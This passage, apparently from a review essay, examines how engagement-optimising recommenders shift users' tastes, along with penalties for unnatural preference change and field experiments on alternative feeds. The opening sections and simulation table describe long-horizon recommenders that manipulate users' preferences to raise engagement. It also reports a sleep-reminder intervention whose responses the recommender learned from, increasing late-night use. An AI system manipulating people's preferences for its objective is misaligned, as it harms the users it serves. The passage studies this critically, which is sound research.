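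The rule protects every self, but this gives a veto even to a self who would exist only if the feed created them. It seems strange to withhold calm content from someone because a person they might have become would have found it dull. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule will often make doing nothing the only permissible option, and suggest that designers then ask whether to build the system at all.

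### Why forbidding all change fails

Requiring a recommender to leave people's tastes unchanged would also rule out most of what makes a good recommendation valuable. Suppose the ten-step example used gossip clips instead of calm content, and films on bicycle repair instead of outrage. The first film is dull and gives the user 0.3, but once they understand how gears work, each later film gives 0.9. The totals are still 6.0 for the clips and 8.4 for the films, and the films are still worth only 3.0 by the user's original taste, but most people would call this change learning rather than manipulation.

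The numbers are the same in both stories, so any formula that uses only those numbers must permit both shifts or forbid both. A language course, a difficult novel and therapy all work partly by changing what someone enjoys or wants.

A recommender can't avoid having some effect on what its users want. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes how a system that nudges people towards certain content can change their preferences through a feedback loop, since people's preferences both affect what they do and are affected by it. Even a feed that showed a new user only what they already liked would probably change their tastes by strengthening them.

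### Penalties for unnatural change

A less drastic approach is to penalise only changes that wouldn't have happened anyway. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues train a model on people's past choices to infer their tastes and how those tastes develop, then use it to simulate a new recommender's effects before launch. They reward the recommender for the sum of three scores: how much users value the chosen items by their current tastes, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed "naturally".

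Ideally, a natural change would be one that a person made with access to all content and full control over how their tastes developed. Nobody can observe such a person, so the researchers use people who see random recommendations. These are the average totals for simulated users:

| Recommender | By current taste | By original taste | By natural taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
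| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system without the penalty did best when judged by users' current tastes, but its choices had negative value when judged by their earlier tastes or the tastes they would have developed naturally. The penalty removed most of the shift in tastes. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, which the researchers describe as slight but a company would notice.

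These totals use the simulated users' actual tastes, which a platform can't see. When the researchers used their learned model instead, they estimated the unpenalised system's score by natural taste at 2.05, when the correct figure was −1.09, but the penalised system still ranked higher. The researchers also concentrated the users' starting tastes in one place and made some other tastes easier to serve, so that a long-horizon system would gain by changing users' tastes.

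Whether the penalty protects the user depends on how their taste would have changed naturally. In the ten-step example, if the user would have kept their original taste, the three scores add up to 6.0 + 6.0 + 6.0 = 18.0 for calm content and 8.4 + 3.0 + 3.0 = 14.4 for outrage, so the penalty protects them. Now suppose that a random feed would have opened with an outrage post and changed the user's taste after the first step. Judged by that natural taste, the calm path is worth 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.5 and the outrage path 8.4. The totals become 13.5 for calm and 19.8 for outrage, so the same formula now favours outrage.

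A random feed isn't neutral, because it reflects whatever people have uploaded. If creators post a lot of outrage because an earlier ranking rewarded it, changes in users who see a random feed will partly reflect that ranking. In simulations from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), removing the recommender's incentive to change users slowed the drift in their tastes, but even random recommendations caused some drift.

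The method also has to assume that natural changes are at least acceptable. A recommender that imitates those changes doesn't help someone who would have drifted into gambling without the feed. If the person watching repair films wouldn't have discovered them in a random feed, the formula penalises the films as it penalises outrage. The penalty is probably most useful as a warning. When a new recommender changes people's tastes much more than a random one does, the company should investigate before launching it.

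### Asking people how they want to change

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that only users can say which changes they welcome. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wanting to enjoy exercise or to care less about celebrity gossip. The two versions of the ten-step example feel so different because many people would like to enjoy repairing a bicycle, but few would like to enjoy being angry.

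Meta-preferences can shift too, so it would help for a platform to ask people in advance which interests they would like to develop, and ask them months later whether they like how their tastes have changed. The person who learned to repair a bicycle would probably approve both times. The person who came to enjoy outrage might approve only afterwards, and the poet only beforehand. Approval at both times doesn't prove that a change was good, but it is much harder to produce by manipulation than approval at the end.

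The first question is harder to answer because people like the man who grew up in a monastery don't know what they are missing. A platform could let them try a few unfamiliar things, then ask again before recommending more.

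## What field experiments on feeds have found

Many worries about optimising a feed come from models and simulations. In a field experiment, researchers give a random group of real users a different feed and compare them with users who keep the existing feed.

### Five alternative feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five alternative rankings with the ones that Facebook, X and Reddit normally use. Three came from a competition that the researchers ran and academics judged, and the other two were the researchers' own. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each platform's posts and sent them to the researchers' server, which returned an altered feed.

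The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey and 17,095 installed the extension, but many soon removed it. The final sample is the 9,386 people who answered the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week.

Four of the rankings aimed to reduce affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. They did this mainly through bridging, which means favouring content that people on opposing sides both approve of, or that has qualities thought to ease division. The fifth, Add News, aimed to improve knowledge of current events. These are the effects in SD, with an asterisk where p is below 0.05:

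| Ranking | Change to the feed | Polarisation | Well-being | Experience of the platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | 0.003 | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | 0.013 | −0.064* |
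| Diverse Approval | Replaces political and social posts with ones that a language model expects both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.013 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.016 | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.003 | −0.038* |

The fall in polarisation includes a drop of 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties, which averaged about 40 degrees. The gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so this would undo two and a half years of growth. But the 1.5-degree drop on its own is significant only at the 10% level. The experiment also had ten main outcomes, and even if none of them had really changed, the chance of at least one result as strong as the fall in polarisation would be about one in five. All five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, though, which makes luck a less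 likely explanation.

### What the well-being result rules out

Participants rated how often in the past two weeks they had felt cheerful, calm and active, had woken up rested, and had found their daily life interesting. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the plan that the team registered before the new rankings began, lists these answers first among the main outcomes. The null result therefore concerns an outcome that the team had chosen in advance.

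The estimated effect on well-being was −0.003 SD, with a standard error of 0.019. The 95% confidence interval is

−0.003 ± 1.96 × 0.019 = −0.040 to 0.034 SD

This interval excludes an average improvement as large as the one from leaving Facebook in the deactivation experiments (0.060 to 0.09 SD), although those experiments used different questions. It doesn't exclude an improvement or a loss of 0.03 SD. The intervals for single rankings are wider. The one for Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic runs from about −0.05 to 0.06 SD.

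The experiment also changed very little of what people saw. The extension worked only on computers, where participants spent an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms combined, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. People who left Facebook in 2018 gained about an hour a day and 0.09 SD of well-being. If a better feed did as much good per minute as leaving did, and the benefit were proportional to time, the expected effect would be

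(8.5 / 60) × 0.09 = 0.013 SD

Stray and colleagues would have needed about 17 times as much data to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence against large effects from re-ranking a few minutes of feed, but weak evidence about what a platform could achieve by re-ranking the whole feed.

### Worse experiences and less time on Facebook

The table's last column comes from the Neely index, a set of questions from an ongoing survey of people's experiences on social media. For each platform, people said whether in the past two weeks they had experienced a meaningful connection, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The index combines good and bad experiences, so a lower score could mean fewer good ones or more bad ones.

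Its standard error was 0.012 SD, compared with 0.019 for well-being, so a survey would need about two and a half times as many people to measure well-being as precisely. This fits earlier experience at Facebook. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* describes an apparently internal study of ranking changes and well-being, which concluded that "we probably can’t rely on summative sentiment surveys for future work" and recommended asking about specific experiences instead. Such questions give clearer results but reveal less about people's lives. For example, someone who sees more depressing news might rate their experience lower even though their life is going no worse.

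Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the fall in the index. Both added posts to people's feeds from accounts they didn't follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts to make room. Stray and colleagues suggest that people find it unpleasant to read negative news and posts that contradict their preconceptions. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, adds that the researchers hadn't really tested the rankings on users beforehand. A company would normally run such tests, and might have fixed some of the faults.

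The summary's title makes the effect on engagement sound better than it was. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.20, while time on X rose by 0.32. Participants spent only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook on their computers and 3 minutes on X, so Facebook lost about 7% of their time and X gained about 11%. A manager at Facebook could reasonably refuse a change that reduced time on the site by 7%.

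Stray and colleagues report the time figures as the effects of all five rankings, but their supplement gives almost exactly the same numbers for the two Uprank Bridging rankings alone. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and only +0.13 on X, where Diverse Approval reduced use by half a minute. The rise on X is probably real for some of the rankings, but 0.32 minutes may overstate it for all five together.

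The team expects larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking, because the platform could change feeds on phones as well, people who become less hostile would share less hostile posts, and creators would adapt to what the ranking rewards. This is plausible, but if re-ranking a few minutes a day made the platforms slightly less pleasant, re-ranking an hour a day, with phones included, might make them noticeably less pleasant.

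### A sleep reminder that kept people up

Stray and colleagues' extension rearranged posts after each platform had chosen them, but did not change the platforms' own recommenders. When a company intervenes inside its recommender, the system can learn from how people respond and produce results nobody intended. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an example from a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users.

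In the spring of 2022 the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. It then randomly chose 10% of users for a campaign that lasted about a week. If one of these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender scored each reminder video by

score = usual score + b

where b was a fixed bonus. The bonus made a reminder more likely to reach the feed without guaranteeing it, and it stopped once the user had received one. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from the campaign group and 100,000 from the rest. In the campaign group 18.5% received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others.

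During the campaign, average late-night use was 14.75% higher in the campaign group, and total use of the app 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. If the whole increase came from the extra 16% of users who received a reminder, their late-night use nearly doubled, a surprisingly large effect for one clip of less than thirty seconds in a feed of about 400 videos a day.

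Luo and colleagues explain this by what the recommender learned. A recommender that underestimates someone's interest in a subject rarely shows it to them, so it gets little data that could correct the mistake. Suppose videos need a score of 0.3 to reach the feed, and the system gives celebrity clips 0.2 for a user whose interest in them would justify 0.5. It never shows her one, so its estimate stays too low. The platform then adds a bonus of 0.15 to reminders to go to bed, which puts one featuring an actor into her feed. She watches it to the end because she likes the actor. The system treats this as evidence of what will keep her watching, raises its estimate for celebrity clips to 0.4, and keeps showing them after the bonus has gone.

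Some of the data fit this explanation well. The campaign group's feeds changed for weeks, even though the bonus had ended. Topics that fans of celebrity content also tended to watch gained the largest shares, which suggests that the system had updated its estimate of people's tastes. Viewing of live streams, which weren't part of the campaign, stayed the same. If the reminders had only made people like the app more, they would probably have watched more live streams too.

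Other results fit this explanation less well. In the weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.6% relative to its previous level, while games' share rose by 3.9%. The time of day could also explain these changes, because the recommender takes it into account. People who stayed up later for any reason would see more of whatever it recommends at night, which may include a lot of games. Luo and colleagues also predicted that the campaign would add the most celebrity content for people who had previously received a moderate amount of it. The estimates are in the predicted direction, but the differences between the groups aren't statistically significant. The campaign clearly increased late-night use, but the explanation is plausible rather than proven because nobody examined the recommender's internal workings.

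Luo and colleagues measured viewing time and the number of videos watched, but not sleep or well-being, and they leave users' welfare as an open question. People may have enjoyed the better-matched videos more, but the extra viewing was concentrated between 1 and 5 a.m., so some of them probably lost sleep.

The experiment shows a problem with adding a well-being intervention to a recommender that still maximises engagement. People's responses to the intervention become training data for maximising engagement. A platform could exclude responses to the reminders from training, but if people form a habit of staying up, the recommender will still learn from what they watch at 3 a.m.

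### Taking hostile posts out of X

Other researchers have asked people how they feel while using a changed feed. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to change the feeds of 1,256 American X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used a language model to check political posts for eight kinds of antidemocratic or hostile content, such as support for political violence or undemocratic candidates. Posts with at least four of these kinds made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

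The experiment lasted ten days, and feeds stayed the same for the first three. For the next seven, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, with a separate control group for each change. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, an earlier version of the paper, give these results:

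| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to these posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed, out of 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Calm and excitement while using the feed | No significant change | No significant change |
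| Emotions over the past week, asked afterwards | No significant change | No significant change |

The result is more convincing because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The four rows about emotions matter most for well-being. Removing hostile posts made people less angry and sad at the time, but it didn't make them noticeably calmer and had no clear effect on how they remembered the week. The momentary and weekly results differ partly because the extension showed its questions where a hostile post had just appeared or would have appeared, which is when the two feeds differed most. A hedonist would count a few less angry minutes as a real gain, however quickly people forgot them, while someone who cares about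 life satisfaction would want evidence of a more lasting effect.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement either, but their experiment was too small to rule out effects that a company would care about. People shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in their control group. That rate is more than a third lower, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

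A longer experiment on Bluesky with a similar aim made feeds more diverse for two months. Northwestern University (2026) reports that this reduced people's exposure to toxic content and that they enjoyed the platform as much as before. Bluesky's users lean left and people's own behaviour changed only modestly, so the result may not carry over to a larger, more hostile platform. Enjoyment also measures satisfaction with the platform rather than well-being.

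### Returning to a chronological feed

Before these experiments, researchers usually tested a chronological feed as the alternative. Working with Meta, researchers tried one on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 presidential election, from September to December according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. People with a chronological feed spent less time on Facebook and therefore saw less content that reinforced their existing beliefs, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. But their political attitudes and level of polarisation didn't detectably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources also had no detectable effect on polarisation.

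In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues switched users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. According to Stray and colleagues' summary, the results were mixed for engagement and political opinions, and affective polarisation did not change.

The studies that did reduce polarisation tested different feeds, which may explain why their results appear to conflict with these. A chronological feed removes the platform's ranking without selecting for anything better, so it can add hostile posts as well as remove them. The newer experiments target particular kinds of content. Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives this difference as the most likely reason for the conflicting results, which is reasonable, though the studies also differ in year, platform and participants.

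For the same reason, a chronological feed is a poor test of whether a recommender could improve people's lives. Any effect on mood is also hard to interpret, because people with a chronological feed use the platform less. If they felt better, the cause might be the posts they saw or the time they spent elsewhere.

### Measuring well-being is different from training on it

None of these feeds chose posts by their predicted effect on well-being. Some experiments measured well-being after changing the feed for another reason, and others trained on something narrower:

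| Experiment | What determined the new ranking | Outcome closest to well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge | Bridging, fewer toxic posts, or more news | Well-being: no detected effect |
| Hostile posts on X | Political hostility | Anger and sadness at the time: lower with fewer hostile posts |
| Sleep reminders | The usual score plus a temporary bonus | Late-night use: higher |
| Facebook's 2018 change | Predicted interactions between people | Well-being: no detected effect |
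| Kuaishou's EASQ | Behaviour and predicted satisfaction | Satisfaction with videos: slightly higher |

Facebook's 2018 change came closest to an attempt to raise well-being, but it ranked posts by predicted interactions. If a feed designed for another purpose has no effect on well-being, that doesn't show that training a feed on well-being fails.

Because survey answers are scarce and noisy, KGI notes, platforms often use them to follow general sentiment and not to optimise the feed directly.

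A study on Facebook comes closer to letting users train a feed on their own judgement. *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, a WIRED article by researchers from several universities, describes the design of their ongoing study with Meta employees, in which Facebook adjusts its ranking for volunteers in response to their feedback over several months. This improves on a browser extension because Facebook can choose from everything it could show someone and can keep adjusting the ranking as feedback comes in. But people who volunteer to give months of feedback are probably unusual, so even if they reported better experiences, a platform would still have to find out whether the ranking helps people who ignore surveys. It would also have to find out whether better experiences on Facebook lead to better lives.

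### What a convincing test would need

Suppose a platform trains a ranking on people's considered answers about how they spent the past month. To test whether it improves their lives, the platform would randomly give some users the new ranking on all their devices and leave the others on the old one. By the earlier calculation, detecting an effect of 0.01 SD would take about 157,000 survey answers from each group. Stray and colleagues spent more than $400,000 on recruitment, or about $43 for each of their 9,386 participants. At that price, outside researchers would pay over $13 million to recruit 314,000 people, and more to allow for dropouts. A large platform already has the users, so its main costs would be the surveys and any lost revenue.

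The comparison would have to last long enough for people's habits to change. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take around three months to adjust to a new ranking, but some of the reversals described earlier may have taken longer. A year would be a sensible minimum. The platform should repeatedly survey everyone it originally assigned, to see whether an effect grows or fades.

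If people with the new ranking felt better but also used the app less, the platform would need to know whether the ranking itself or the reduced use had helped. A third group could keep the old ranking but get a feed short enough to cut their use by about the same amount. If this group improved equally, the new ranking would have helped mainly by reducing time on the app. That would be useful to know because a time limit is much simpler to build than a new recommender.

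The sleep reminders suggest two more precautions. The platform should record how the mix of recommended subjects changes during the test, to detect whether the recommender has learned something unexpected. It should also train a separate model for each group. Luo and colleagues point out that a shared model can apply what it learns from one group to the other group's feeds, which makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

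Assigning individuals at random still misses effects that work through friends and creators. To include those, a platform could give whole towns or countries the new ranking, but it would need many more people, because people in the same place resemble one another. With m respondents per town, and a share r of the variation in well-being lying between towns, the required number of people is multiplied by

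1 + (m − 1) × r

With 1,000 respondents per town and r = 0.01, the multiplier is about 11, so the test needs 1.7 million people in each group instead of 157,000. Asking people the same questions before the change would reduce the number needed, because their earlier answers would help account for lasting differences in well-being between towns. But even an experiment on whole towns wouldn't capture how creators with national audiences respond.

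Researchers who don't work for the platform should also run the surveys, using questions the company hasn't used to train its recommender, so that outsiders have a reason to believe the result. They could ask both groups about their lives and whether they regret their time on the platform. Asking about regret isn't enough on its own, because people can't regret effects they haven't noticed.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025) proposes US policies that combine assessments of long-term impact, better user choices and defaults, and public disclosure of how recommenders work. Platforms would have to publish the data and weights they use in ranking and their metrics for long-term user value. The institute argues that disclosure would let outsiders understand the trade-offs and would motivate companies to serve users' long-term interests. The second claim is less certain, because a company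 could disclose that it rewards time spent and continue to do so.

KGI also wants platforms to disclose how they assess the teams that design recommenders. This could matter more than the weights. If a company runs a careful year-long test of well-being but bases bonuses on daily active users, its managers will have little reason to launch a feed that makes people happier but brings them back less often.
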